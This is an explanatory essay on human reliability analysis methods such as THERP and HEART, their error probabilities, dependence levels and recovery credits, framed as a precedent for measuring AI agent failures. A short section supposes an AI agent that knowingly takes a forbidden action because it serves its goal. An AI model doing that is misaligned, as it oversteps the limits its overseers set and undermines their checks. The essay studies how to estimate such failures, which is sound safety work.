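# Human reliability analysis as a precedent for estimating how often AI agents fail on purpose

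## How a human failure is given a probability, and which failures were left out

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a set of methods for identifying how people can fail in a hazardous system and estimating how likely each failure is. Most of it was developed for nuclear power. An analyst takes a task, such as reopening a valve after maintenance, works out what could go wrong, and estimates a probability of failure, such as one in three hundred attempts. That estimate goes into a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which calculates how often accidents should happen from the probabilities of the failures that lead to them.

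The best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) traces to a 1962 symposium where Alan Swain of Sandia Laboratories presented it. Swain and his colleagues spent the 1960s collecting data on human performance, mainly to support the reliability of nuclear weapons assembly, before applying the technique to reactors.

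### Why reactor studies needed numbers for people

In the mid-1960s the Atomic Energy Commission, then the American regulator, judged a reactor design by whether it could survive a fixed list of "credible" accidents. For each accident, such as a large loss of coolant, analysts assumed that the worst single component failure happened as well, such as the loss of one part of the emergency water supply. *An Overview of the Evolution of Human Reliability Analysis* (Forester, Cooper and colleagues, 2009) describes later doubts that some combinations of several failures might be more likely than the single failure on the list, and that even improbable events could add up to a real public risk as the number of reactors grew.

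The Commission responded with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400), the first large-scale use of PRA. Its main tool was the event tree, which starts from something going wrong and forks wherever a piece of equipment or a person may or may not do what the situation requires.

A small invented example shows why people need numbers too. Suppose a plant loses its normal cooling water once in ten years. A standby pump should then start by itself, and it fails to do so once in a hundred demands. When that happens an operator has to start the pump by hand, and the operator also fails once in a hundred times. The tree has three branches:

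| What happens | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| The pump starts by itself | 0.1 × 0.99 | 0.099 |
| The pump does not start, and the operator starts it | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.00099 |
| The pump does not start, and the operator fails to start it | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.00001 |

Only the bottom branch leaves the reactor without cooling, which happens about once in 100,000 years. An analyst with no figure for the operator would have to assume either that the operator always succeeds, which removes the accident from the study, or that the operator always fails, which raises its frequency to once in a thousand years. The engineering is the same in both cases, so a risk study that leaves out the operator can be wrong by a very large factor in either direction.

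Operating experience supported this. Forester and colleagues cite industry data in which human performance problems accounted for 51% of 180 "significant" events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984. Such percentages depend a good deal on what is counted, such as whether a badly designed valve is treated as a human error, but the human share is not small by any reasonable count.

According to Forester and colleagues, the Reactor Safety Study's team had little to work with, used some simple models, and argued that operators probably did more good than harm overall. Later reviewers criticised the lack of thorough modelling. Swain and Guttmann, who had done the study's human reliability work, then set out their methods at length in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980). They explain that the study contained only summaries, so readers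 had trouble seeing where its figures for human failure came from. The wording below is from the draft circulated in October 1980; the final edition appeared in 1983.

### The human error probability

The basic quantity is the human error probability (HEP):

HEP = number of errors of a given type ÷ number of opportunities for that error

If maintenance crews have to reopen a type of valve 2,000 times and leave it shut six times, the human error probability (HEP) is 0.003. This is a probability per demand, or each time someone has to do the task, so an analyst who needs an hourly rate has to convert it. Boring puts typical values for skilled actions between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, within a full range from 1 in 100,000 to certain failure.

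Analysts adjust these figures for the circumstances. A performance shaping factor is a condition, such as time pressure or poor labelling, that raises or lowers the probability of failure. Dependence is the degree to which one failure makes the next more likely, as when a second operator trusts the first one's reading. Recovery credit lowers an estimate because someone may notice the error and correct it.

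Swain and Guttmann had few counts from actual plants to use in this division. Most of their human error probabilities are expert judgement or extrapolations from related tasks, some of them "only marginally related". They call this a regrettable state of affairs, and therefore attach a range to their estimates. For example, .01 (.002 to .02) means that their best guess is one in a hundred and that they see about a 10% chance of the true value falling outside the brackets. They also repeat a comparison by the Danish specialist Jens Rasmussen, who likened such a handbook to a surgical manual for a ship's captain. The captain can handle many cases with it, but some still need a surgeon.

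### Leaving something out and doing something extra

An error of omission is a failure to take a required action, and an error of commission is an action that makes matters worse. In the invented tree, an operator who never starts the pump commits an error of omission. An operator who shuts down a running pump commits an error of commission, and the tree has no branch for that.

The gap is typical. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (April 2005) explains why. Operating procedures list what operators have to do, so an analyst can consider what follows if they skip each step. No such list exists for the things operators should not do, and many practitioners thought there were too many possibilities to manage. Modelling these errors of commission explicitly was generally beyond the practice of the time. The guide recommends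 that future studies attempt it and, at a minimum, asks analysts to look for conditions that make such errors likely.

Swain and Guttmann set apart the "extraneous act", in which a person adds a step that nobody should have performed, and call it the weak link in human reliability analysis. They write that nobody can anticipate all such acts, and that often the best an analyst can do is give a very broad range that hopefully includes the true probability. This matters for deliberate damage because many of the things a person might do to harm a plant are extraneous acts, which the methods handled badly even when nobody intended harm.

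### From slips to sabotage

Omission and commission describe what happened at the controls, while the terms slip, lapse, mistake and violation describe what the person intended. Forester and colleagues use these four terms, which come from the behavioural sciences, in their overview, but their list does not include sabotage.

| Failure | What the person intended | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Slip or lapse | The right action, which then went wrong or slipped the person's mind | Turning the switch next to the correct one |
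| Mistake | An action that did not fit the actual situation | Following the procedure for a different fault |
| Violation | To break a rule, without the aim of causing harm | Doing all the work at a distant location in one visit, out of sequence, to avoid changing protective clothing twice |
| Sabotage | To cause damage | Disabling a safety pump so that it will not run in an emergency |

The important distinction for risk studies is in the lower half of this table. In a violation, the person knowingly breaks a rule, but "without any intention of harm", as Forester and colleagues put it. They add that nuclear analysts often say "circumvention" instead, because "violation" has a legal meaning in a regulated industry. This usage explains the phrase "intentional action or circumvention" in one of the four definitions of human error in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for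 the American regulator (Kelly and Boring, 2009).

So the field never wholly excluded deliberate rule breaking, though it fit awkwardly. Forester and colleagues also sort errors by the kind of thinking involved: routine manual action, following stored rules, or reasoning from knowledge. That scheme has a place for slips, lapses and mistakes, but not for violations.

### What the scope statements exclude

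Swain and Guttmann write at the end of their list of limitations that the handbook "does not deal with malevolent behavior", a point "which some may consider a limitation". The handbook covers people who intend to do the correct thing and sometimes fail. Swain and Guttmann describe malevolent behaviour as deliberate and calculated to produce a harmful effect, so they do not count it as error.

Some deliberate acts still count as human error. A few pages later they say that the usual definition leaves out malevolence but includes "intentional errors", in which the operator intends an act that is incorrect but believes it is correct or better than the prescribed method. The operator may deliberately violate standard operating rules as a result. Their examples include staff who loosen the settings at which equipment trips, because management has punished them harshly for shutdowns that turned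 out to be unnecessary, and an operator who vents slightly radioactive pressure to the atmosphere instead of waiting for the automatic systems to deal with it.

The examples stretch the definition. Swain and Guttmann allow that an operator may ignore a written procedure because he is "truly lazy", or may vent the pressure simply because he is impatient. Neither person need believe that his way is better. In practice, the handbook draws the line at whether the person wants to cause harm, so it can include a knowing breach of the rules. Some breaches may also enter the figures, since the handbook has a table of estimated probabilities for the nonuse and misuse of written procedures. But a single figure for nonuse doesn't separate the people who forgot the procedure from those who decided against it.

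The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2005 guide is narrower. Its chapter on errors of commission gives two premises for judging whether a situation might lead operators into a harmful action. The first is that operators act rationally, with the gloss "e.g., no sabotage". A saboteur can also reason well, so the premise actually requires that operators want what the plant's owners want. The second is that the crew chooses its procedures and training guidance according to what the instruments show. Given both premises, harmful actions come from misleading information or from procedures that do not fit the situation. The guide therefore excludes sabotage explicitly and, for errors of commission, leaves very little room for violations, in which an operator reads the instruments correctly, knows the procedure and departs from it anyway.

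### Why they left it out

In their introduction, Swain and Guttmann exclude malevolent acts because malevolence is, by definition, not error. That explains why the handbook leaves them out, but not why a study of total plant risk should do without a probability for malevolent acts. The practical reasons mostly follow from how the method works.

One reason it is hard to give sabotage a probability is the lack of data. Estimating a human error probability (HEP) requires a count of failures and a count of opportunities. Both were scarce even for ordinary valve work, which crews do all the time. Sabotage is rarer, the people responsible try to hide it, and it isn't obvious what counts as an opportunity. Every shift worked by every person with access to the equipment might be one.

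A larger count would not necessarily help, because the frequency may not be stable. Operators who confuse two similar switches will probably go on confusing them at about the same rate until someone changes the labels. A saboteur chooses the moment and the target, and may wait for months if the guards change their routine. Past frequency is a much poorer guide to what such a person will do next. (One could object that insurers manage to put rates on theft and arson, which are also deliberate. They have very large numbers of cases to work from, though, and a nuclear industry with any comparable record of sabotage would have more urgent problems than its risk models.)

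Swain and Guttmann look for the causes of error in the work situation, such as poor layout or badly written procedures, because a plant can fix those and because they thought blaming individuals got in the way of finding the fix. This approach is sensible for honest errors, but it gives an analyst little to work with when the main cause of a failure is the person's motives.

Finally, other people handled plant security. Swain and Guttmann list security among the tasks they had not studied, and the 2005 guide mentions safeguards only as a related area where parts of its advice may be useful. This division of labour is reasonable as long as readers of a risk figure know that it gives the frequency of accidents assuming nobody is trying to cause one.

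The 2005 guide does partly acknowledge that the models are incomplete. When several human failures occur in one accident sequence, multiplying their probabilities can produce an absurdly small number. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggests that the combined figure should not go below about 0.00001, because it is hard to rule out events that the models do not usually treat, such as a heart attack. An insider disabling several safeguards at once would be another such event. If that happened in more than one sequence in 100,000, the suggested floor would be too low, and the method would not reveal the error.

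### The question for AI agents

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built on a language model, that takes a series of actions towards a goal. The definitions above apply to its honest errors without much trouble. It may also fail on purpose, when it has the information that an action is forbidden but takes the action anyway because that serves the goal. Such a failure need not involve any wish to do damage, so it may be closer to a violation than to sabotage. Either way, it belongs to the class of failure that human reliability analysis covered poorly or set aside.

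The quantity to estimate is an agent's propensity, or how often it chooses a forbidden action when it is able to take it. One can try to measure this over many runs, where a run is one complete execution of a task by an agent or a group of agents. Propensity is then calculated like a human error probability, by dividing the number of failures by the number of opportunities. It is still an open question whether failures that an agent chooses occur at a steady enough rate for this ratio to predict future failures.

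## Calculating the chance of an uncorrected operator mistake with THERP

THERP combines the chance that someone makes a mistake with the chance that nobody corrects it in time. If a crew leaves a valve shut on Monday and a colleague reopens it on Tuesday, the mistake will probably never contribute to an accident, so a risk study mostly needs the probability that both the crew and the colleague fail. Swain (1963) presented an early version as an extension of L. W. Rook's work on errors in industrial production. The method still reflects this origin by treating a job as a series of small operations, each with its own defect rate.

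*A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) gives the step-by-step instructions that go with Swain and Guttmann's handbook. Its running example is a crew responding to a small leak of reactor coolant.

### From the job to an event tree

The analyst first visits the plant and has operators talk through the job until the analyst could more or less do it. The analyst then does a task analysis, splitting the job into steps and listing the likely errors at each one. This requires detailed knowledge of the plant. In Bell and Swain's example, an operator has to work two large valves in a hallway. Bell and Swain assign no error for picking the wrong valve, because the only others nearby are too small to confuse with them. They don't know the layout of four switches in a ventilation room, so they assume the worst and give each switch its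 own selection error.

The errors then go onto an event tree like the one for the standby pump in the previous section, but for a single job. At each fork the left branch is success and the right branch is failure. Bell and Swain usually follow only the path on which everything goes right. Once an error is enough to make the job fail, they stop there and return later to ask whether anyone might have caught it. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the errors that matter, each given that the earlier steps went well, then:

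P(failure) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The systems analysts, rather than the human reliability analyst, decide which errors matter, because they know what each valve does. In the example, they looked at 27 possible control-room errors and kept nine as contributors to failure. They dropped 16 as harmless to the system and set two aside for separate study because the Three Mile Island accident had made those two especially sensitive.

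### Looking up the error probabilities

For each error the analyst looks for the closest description in the handbook's tables. These are some of the values that Bell and Swain take from the 1983 edition:

| Error | Probability |
|---|---|
| Leaving out one step of a long written procedure that has no boxes to tick | 0.01 |
| Misreading a value on a graph | 0.01 |
| Misreading a value on a chart recorder | 0.006 |
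| Misreading a value on an analogue meter | 0.003 |
| Choosing the wrong switch among similar-looking ones | 0.003 |
| Choosing the wrong switch from a clearly marked group | 0.001 |
| Misreading a digital display | 0.001 |
| Turning a two-position switch the wrong way | 0.0001 |

The differences make sense, since a digital display is easier to read than a graph and clear grouping makes a wrong choice less likely. It is harder to explain how anyone arrived at 0.006 for a chart recorder. Part of the background is Swain's weapons-assembly data, which Boring identifies as the Sandia Human Error Rate Bank. The 1980 draft by Swain and Guttmann lists a wider set of sources: nuclear plants and their simulators, process industries, military and industrial records, field studies, laboratory experiments with artificial tasks, and expert opinion.

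Bell and Swain defend the use of figures from outside nuclear plants by arguing that a task can involve the same cues, responses and responsibilities in two places, so that the only significant difference may be the name of the facility. That is a fair argument for reading a meter. It is weaker for working out what has gone wrong in a reactor, and they concede that there is little information on errors of interpretation or decision. For diagnosis the handbook has a separate model, in which the chance of failure depends on how long the whole control-room crew has had since the first compelling sign of trouble. Bell and Swain also tell analysts to replace the handbook's figures whenever they have better ones, and they say outright that the underlying models lack strict validation. (The simulator tests that later checked such predictions have their own section below.)

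### What the error factor covers

Bell and Swain usually treat a table value as the median of a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the probability follows a bell curve. Dividing the median by a number called the error factor gives the 5th percentile, and multiplying by it gives the 95th. Most of the values above have an error factor of 3, which gives a median of 0.003 a range from 0.001 to 0.009.

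A lognormal curve suits error probabilities because they cannot fall below zero and tend to differ by multiples. For example, a confusing panel might triple an error rate, while a good one might cut it to a third. The curve also has a long upper tail, so it allows for a few people or plants that do much worse than the rest. Swain and Guttmann evidently thought the exact shape mattered little, since one section of their draft is titled "Relative Unimportance of Assumed Distributions".

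The shape does have one practical consequence. The average of a lognormal distribution is higher than its median, by an amount that grows with the error factor:

σ = ln(error factor) ÷ 1.645

mean = median × exp(σ² ÷ 2)

The mean is about 1.25 times the median with an error factor of 3, and about 2.7 times the median with an error factor of 10. An analyst who needs an average frequency but uses medians throughout can therefore noticeably underestimate it.

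The range covers differences in skill and experience between workers, and differences in equipment and surroundings that the table does not list separately. Unless a table states otherwise, Bell and Swain assume licensed and qualified staff who have been in their present jobs for at least six months, at a plant with roughly average administrative control. They also assume that the plant is running normally, the control room is reasonably comfortable, and nobody is wearing protective clothing. The bounds are based on judgement, and Bell and Swain say that they are not statistical confidence limits, so an error factor of 3 does not mean that 90% of a measured sample of operators fell inside the range.

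### Adjusting for stress and surroundings

The analyst uses performance shaping factors to correct for conditions that differ from those assumptions. Some factors affect a single step. If the labels on one panel are unusually bad, the analyst moves the error probability for that panel towards its upper bound. Other factors affect nearly everything the crew does. The main one in the example is stress, which Bell and Swain rate as moderately high because the crew is following an emergency procedure. For experienced staff, this doubles the error probability on step-by-step tasks, such as turning a switch, and multiplies it by five on dynamic tasks, where the operator has to keep track of several things or make decisions. The probability of misreading the pressure chart while monitoring the reactor therefore rises from 0.006 to 0.03.

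An operator has three jobs to do outside the control room, on different levels of the plant, each with a basic omission probability of 0.01. Stress doubles this to 0.02. Protective clothing doubles it again to 0.04, because the clothing is hot and uncomfortable and people hurry to get out of it. Together with a small chance that nobody gives the order, this comes to about a 12% chance of missing at least one job. Bell and Swain admit that doubling twice is conservative and that some analysts might find it unreasonable.

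### When the second person makes the same mistake

A second operator in the control room might notice that the first has misread the pressure chart. Bell and Swain judge that the second operator would catch about half of the errors, because in their example this operator is on the telephone, directing a junior colleague elsewhere in the plant, and mostly trusts the person at the panels. If each operator alone would misread the chart with probability 0.03, the probability that both fail is 0.01545, about 17 times the 0.0009 it would be if their errors were independent.

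THERP uses five levels to describe the dependence between two failures. Hamza's *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events* gives the formulas and typical situations. In the formulas, N is the probability of the second failure on its own.

| Dependence | Probability of the second failure, given the first | Typical situation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | Two routine scans of the displays, well apart in time |
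| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | New crewmates who don't yet have much confidence in each other |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | A supervisor and operators working together in normal conditions |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | An operator checking the supervisor's work |
| Complete | 1 | A skipped step that all the later steps rely on |

The formulas all have the form w + (1 − w)N. One can read w as the share of occasions on which the second person repeats the first person's failure. On the remaining occasions, the second person works independently and fails at the usual rate N. The value of w is 0 for zero dependence, 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high and 1 for complete.

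A better checker therefore helps only up to a point. At low dependence, a checker who would miss one error in a thousand when working independently still misses slightly more than 5% of a colleague's errors, because w alone contributes 5%. The step from zero to low dependence is very large for careful people, and in this example it raises the chance of a miss about fiftyfold. According to Hamza, the jump reflects a judgement by THERP's developers that dependent and independent behaviour are different classes of behaviour. When N is 0.01 or less, Bell and Swain let analysts skip the formulas and use 0.05, 0.15 and 0.5 for the three middle levels of dependence.

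Choosing the level of dependence also takes judgement, and it can depend on who is checking whom. In Hamza's example, a supervisor checking an operator in a new crew may have low dependence, while an operator checking the supervisor may have high dependence, because people are reluctant to question their boss in an emergency. In a series of tasks, the model treats each task as dependent only on the one immediately before it, and it assumes that one correct action ends the error-prone state. But an operator who has misunderstood the whole situation could easily get one step right by luck and the next three wrong.

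After these adjustments, Bell and Swain calculate an 8.2% chance of failure from the nine control-room errors. About half of that comes from misreading the pressure chart and the pressure-temperature graph, so those two displays are the obvious ones to improve. They then allow for an alarm that sounds when a water tank runs low, which could remind a crew that had forgotten to act. They assume that ten alarms are sounding at once and that the crew fails to respond to this one with probability 0.05. The alarm removes nearly all of the risk from that omission, but the total falls only to 7.3% because the alarm doesn't reduce the risk of misreading the displays.

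Bell and Swain advise leaving most recovery factors like this one until the end. These factors can only lower the estimate, so analysts can skip them if an accident sequence already looks unimportant without them.

### A valve left shut

Suppose an operator is restoring a cooling line after maintenance and has to reopen a valve, which is one step on a written list. A second person then checks the line. The operator omits the step with probability 0.003, and the checker, working independently, misses the omission with probability 0.1. Conditions are normal, so neither figure needs a correction for stress.

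The tree has three ends. The operator opens the valve 99.7% of the time. With no dependence, the operator forgets and the checker catches it 0.27% of the time (0.003 × 0.9), and the valve stays shut 0.03% of the time (0.003 × 0.1). The other levels of dependence change only the checker's figure:

| Dependence | Checker misses the omission | Valve stays shut |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.1 | 0.0003 |
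| Low | (1 + 1.9) ÷ 20 = 0.145 | 0.000435 |
| Moderate | (1 + 0.6) ÷ 7 ≈ 0.229 | 0.000686 |
| High | (1 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.55 | 0.00165 |
| Complete | 1 | 0.003 |

If the plant does this job a hundred times a year, it should expect to leave the valve shut about once in 33 years at one end of the table and about once in three years at the other. The only difference between the two cases is how far the checker relies on the operator.

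The inputs are also uncertain. Bell and Swain use 0.003 for choosing the wrong switch and 0.01 for leaving out a step of a long list without tick boxes. The handbook sorts omissions by the length of the list and by whether the user has to tick off each item. For omissions, 0.003 is therefore plausible if the list is shorter or has boxes that people use, but it is too low for a long list without them. With 0.01 instead, the results range from 0.001 to 0.01.

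The 0.1 depends on who is checking and how. The handbook has separate tables for checking other people's work, for checking valves that others have operated, and for walk-around inspections, so it has no single figure for "a checker". Bell and Swain's example shows how much the answer can vary:

| What might catch the error | Chance that the error gets past |
|---|---|
| A second control-room operator who is busy on the telephone | A little over 0.5 |
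| The shift supervisor, at low to moderate dependence | About 0.05 to 0.15 |
| One alarm out of ten that are sounding | 0.05 |

The supervisor's range here uses the shortcut values for errors with a small basic probability. A figure of 0.1 falls inside that range but would be far too optimistic for the operator on the telephone. The formulas could also count dependence twice. If the 0.1 came from watching real checkers who knew and trusted their colleagues, it already includes some dependence.

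The result is also uncertain. Suppose the omission has an error factor of 3 and the checker's figure has an error factor of 5, the value Bell and Swain use for the alarm. If the two uncertainties are independent, the product is also lognormal, with an error factor of about 7. The range around 0.0003 is then 0.00004 to 0.002. This range includes the results for low, moderate and high dependence, so a single figure overstates how precisely the chance is known.

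### Why analysts set a minimum

Suppose the plant adds two more checkers, each of whom would independently miss the omission with probability 0.1. The valve then stays shut three times in a million with no dependence, about nine times in a million with low dependence between each person and the next, and about once in two thousand with high dependence. A fourth and fifth checker would reduce the independent figure to three in a hundred million. That figure is not credible, because a shared cause would dominate long before then, such as a drawing that labels the wrong valve and misleads everyone who reads it.

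This is why analysts set a minimum for the joint probability of several human failures. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggests 0.00001, which would replace the results for three checkers at both zero and low dependence. Its guidance for SPAR-H, a simplified descendant of THERP, also includes a cutoff, applied at the end of the calculation, after the correction for dependence.

EPRI, the research institute of the American power industry, reported that analysts had set the minimum in various ways and that no consensus practice existed. It proposed a set of values for different accident contexts, which it expected to revise with experience. Published minimums range from about one in ten thousand to one in a million. They are based mostly on judgement, because it is hard to collect data on combinations of failures that happen once in 100,000 opportunities.

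A minimum is still better than a figure of three in a hundred million, but it erases the differences between estimates that fall below it. If one combination of errors comes out at one in ten million and another at one in a billion, both are raised to the minimum of one in 100,000, and the analyst can no longer tell which is more likely. The plant also can't use the minimum to decide what to fix, because it represents causes that nobody has identified.

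### Later work on dependence

Hamza (2024) describes progress on dependence since THERP as slow. Several later methods kept the five levels or modified them slightly. He mainly objects that these methods treat each human failure as a single event and adjust its probability as a whole, without showing what connects it to the previous failure. His framework breaks each failure into parts, such as misreading the situation or carrying out the response badly, and links only the parts that share a cause.

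He is partly concerned with small modular reactors, where one crew may run several units from a single control room. NuScale Power, an American reactor developer, has sought to justify having three operators run up to 12 units. An error or distraction at one unit could affect the others, and a model that accounts only for the immediately preceding task was not built to handle this.

Complete dependence can also produce a contradiction. Suppose the first task fails with probability 0.01 and the second, taken by itself, with probability 0.001. Under complete dependence, both fail with probability 0.01, which is ten times the total probability that the second fails. This is impossible because two events cannot happen together more often than either one happens. An analyst can avoid the contradiction by reading 0.001 as the second task's failure probability when the first has succeeded. The valve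 example does not have this problem, since a checker can only miss an omission that has already happened.

Newer methods analyze causes in more detail. The NRC now has a model of how the first failure changes the context for later actions. Under the NRC's guidance for applying it, analysts first sort pairs of failures into independent, completely dependent and in between, and only the last group needs further analysis. EPRI (2026) splits a failure into an independent part, a part due to known causes such as a shared procedure, and a part due to unknown causes.

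This is an improvement, mainly because a plant can address a shared procedure once it appears in the model. The part for unknown causes is separate in the model, but it is still a joint minimum whose value the analyst has to choose.

### What the recovery credit assumes

In the valve example, recovery credit is the reduction from 0.003 to 0.0003. The credit is justified only if the omission leaves something visible, such as a valve handle in the wrong position or a flow reading of zero, and the checker looks. It also depends on the person who left out the step not hiding the omission.

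Bell and Swain don't state this as a condition for the credit, but it follows from their initial assumption that all plant staff act in what they believe to be the plant's best interests. They allow for a deliberate departure from procedure only when the operator believes it is justified, much as the handbook's definition of intentional errors does. Such an operator may well leave the valve visibly shut and explain why when asked, in which case the check can still work.

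The calculation is different for an operator who skips the step and records it as done. A checker who compares the list with the record will find no discrepancy, though one who goes to the valve may still find one, unless the operator anticipated the visit. The chance that the checker misses the skipped step could then be anywhere up to 1, as the later cases of falsified inspection rounds and sabotage at the Doel 4 reactor illustrate.

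At a miss rate of 1 the calculation gives 0.003, the same as complete dependence, but this is not a safe upper limit. The 0.003 estimates how often trained people forget a step, and someone who has decided to skip the step may do so every time. A larger error factor would not solve this, because the distribution describes variation among people who are trying to do the job.

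## HEART and the attempt to extend it to rule breaking

The valve calculation in the previous section has no term for an operator who gains something by skipping the step. The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) has one, since it lists an incentive to use a more dangerous procedure among the conditions that make failure more likely. J. C. Williams first outlined the method in 1985, while working for Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board. *Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009), a survey for the British safety regulator, describes it as quick, simple and suitable for any industry. Analysts have used HEART for nuclear plants, chemical works, railways, aircraft and hospitals.

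THERP builds up a probability from many small steps. A HEART analyst usually matches the whole task to the closest of nine general descriptions, looks up the failure probability for that description and multiplies it to allow for bad conditions.

### Nine kinds of task

HEART assumes that how reliable people are depends mainly on the kind of task, and that in perfect conditions they would achieve that level consistently. Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues (2021), in *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART*, reproduce the full list of generic task types, shortened here:

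| Type | Task | Nominal probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| A | Totally unfamiliar, done at speed with no real idea of the consequences | 0.55 |
| B | Changing or restoring a system in one attempt, without supervision or procedures | 0.26 |
| C | Complex, needing a lot of understanding and skill | 0.16 |
| D | Fairly simple, but done quickly or with little attention | 0.09 |
| E | Routine, well practised and quick, needing little skill | 0.02 |
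| F | Changing or restoring a system by following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 |
| G | Completely familiar, done several times an hour by motivated experts with time to correct errors | 0.0004 |
| H | Responding to a system that has an automated supervisor to interpret its state accurately | 0.00002 |
| M | Anything that fits none of the other descriptions | 0.03 |

The highest value is 27,500 times the lowest, so the choice of task type often affects the estimate more than anything the analyst does afterwards. Even changing the type from F to E raises the estimate almost sevenfold. Each value also has a range, which for type F is 0.0008 to 0.007.

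Reopening a valve after maintenance is a type F task. Its nominal value of 0.003 happens to equal the omission probability in the earlier example, but it applies to the whole task and already assumes some checking. An analyst who multiplied it by 0.1 for a checker would count the same check twice.

### The conditions and the formula

HEART's version of performance shaping factors is a list of 38 error producing conditions. Each has a multiplier, which is the most that the condition can raise the probability of failure. The selection below includes the largest multipliers and the conditions that have most to do with a person's motives:

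| Error producing condition | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| A situation that matters but is rare or new to the operator | 17 |
| Too little time to detect and correct errors | 11 |
| A way of overriding information or features that is too easy to reach | 9 |
| A gap between the perceived risk and the real risk | 4 |
| Little or no independent checking | 3 |
| A conflict between immediate and long-term objectives | 2.5 |
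| An incentive to use other, more dangerous procedures | 2 |
| Little or no intrinsic meaning in the task | 1.4 |
| Low workforce morale | 1.2 |

Since most conditions apply only partly, the analyst also judges how far each one applies, on a scale from 0 to 1. HEART calls this the assessed proportion of affect. The human error probability (HEP) is then:

HEP = nominal value × the product of [(multiplier − 1) × assessed proportion + 1] for each condition

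A condition contributes its full multiplier if its proportion is 1, and a factor of 1, which has no effect, if its proportion is 0.

Suppose a crew has to restore a cooling line near the end of a shift. The analyst gives the shortage of time a proportion of 0.4. A quicker but more dangerous method would let everyone go home early, so the analyst gives the incentive to use it a proportion of 1.

- Time shortage: (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5
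- Incentive: (2 − 1) × 1 + 1 = 2
- HEP: 0.003 × 5 × 2 = 0.03

The crew can therefore be expected to fail about once in 33 attempts, and scaling the type F range in the same way gives a failure probability between 0.008 and 0.07. Removing the incentive would halve the estimate to 0.015, while giving the crew enough time would cut it to 0.006, so on these figures the plant should change the schedule first.

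The incentive is number 21 on the published list, and 19 conditions have larger multipliers. One of these is inexperience, with a multiplier of 3, so by this list an operator who has just qualified is more of a problem than one who has a good reason to use the dangerous procedure.

### What the formula can get wrong

The assessed proportion is a matter of judgement. If one analyst had rated the time shortage at 0.2 and another at 0.8, their error probabilities would have been 0.018 and 0.054. Bell and Holroyd warn that two assessors can reach very different results for the same task, partly because the descriptions are open to interpretation.

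Aghaei and colleagues try to improve this judgement by asking each expert for an estimate and a rating of its reliability, then combining the two. In their example, a consultant with more than 14 years in power systems and a safety auditor with about six both judge how far overload affects an application for a work permit. This may well produce better proportions, but it doesn't change the multipliers, so an expert who is completely sure that an incentive applies in full can still only double the estimated probability.

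Some conditions also overlap with the task descriptions. Type D already covers work done quickly, so applying the full multiplier for time shortage counts the hurry twice. The result is a 0.99 probability of failure at a "fairly simple" task. For a type B task, a multiplier of 5 gives 1.3. Analysts are supposed to replace any result above 1 with 1.

The cap prevents impossible probabilities, but it doesn't fix their cause, which is that HEART multiplies the effects of conditions that don't necessarily combine that way. Groth's *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors* uses statistical analysis to look for combinations of conditions that raise the probability of error by more than their net effect would suggest. HEART can't represent these combinations. It also doesn't model dependence between one error and the next, which THERP at least tries to do.

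Even so, the method has done reasonably well in tests. Bell and Holroyd report a 1997 study by Kirwan and colleagues, in which thirty practitioners each estimated thirty error probabilities that the researchers already knew. Ten practitioners used each of HEART, THERP and JHEDI, a quick method developed for the nuclear industry. The estimates from all three methods correlated significantly with the true values, and no method clearly beat the others, although users of all three could have been more consistent.

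That is decent evidence for the method as a whole but much weaker evidence for any one multiplier, because a wrong value for incentives would barely affect the correlation unless incentives mattered in many of the thirty tasks.

### Thirty years of new evidence

The multipliers date from the 1980s, when much less research was available. In *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, Bell and Williams (2016) checked them against work published since then. They screened about 25,000 papers and other sources, including 8,000 papers from the annual meetings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society and some 5,000 items from the internet. They required each study to have at least ten participants per experimental condition, a sample that resembled the working population, and usable data on errors, not just reaction times. They kept 180 papers and estimated a worst-case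 multiplier for each error-producing condition from how its data points clustered.

They kept 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, revised six and added two. All six revisions were increases:

| Condition | Old multiplier | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| High emotional stress | 1.3 | 2 |
| Displays and procedures with inconsistent meanings | 1.2 | 3 |
| A poor or hostile environment | 1.15 | 2 |
| Disrupted sleep | 1.1 | 1.2 for every 24 hours of lost sleep |
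| Unneeded extra team members | 1.03 each | 1.2 |
| Age, for recall, recognition and detection | 1.02 | 1.16 for every ten years |

The new conditions are distraction, with a multiplier of up to 4, and time of day, with a multiplier of 2.4 between the best hour (around 4 p.m.) and the worst (around 3 a.m.).

Some of this rests on very little evidence. Bell and Williams found only one relevant study in thirty years on the effect of extra team members, in which learner drivers failed their test 1.29 times as often when another candidate was in the car. Age was better covered, with about 15 papers. Overall, the 180 papers average fewer than five for each of the forty conditions.

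Bell and Williams kept a condition if new evidence supported it or if they found nothing to challenge it, so a condition could be kept without new support. The incentive condition is one of the 32 they kept, and its multiplier is still 2, but they do not discuss the evidence for it in their summary. They do discuss the conflict between short-term and long-term objectives, and say that nobody had researched it systematically. They regard it as a recognisable problem in commercial work, where people come under pressure to find a quick fix and put off the real repair.

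Williams was reviewing his own method, and his consultancy and the regulator jointly paid for the work. The review discloses gaps in the data, so this is hardly a reason to dismiss it, but an outsider might have been less willing to keep a multiplier for lack of contrary evidence.

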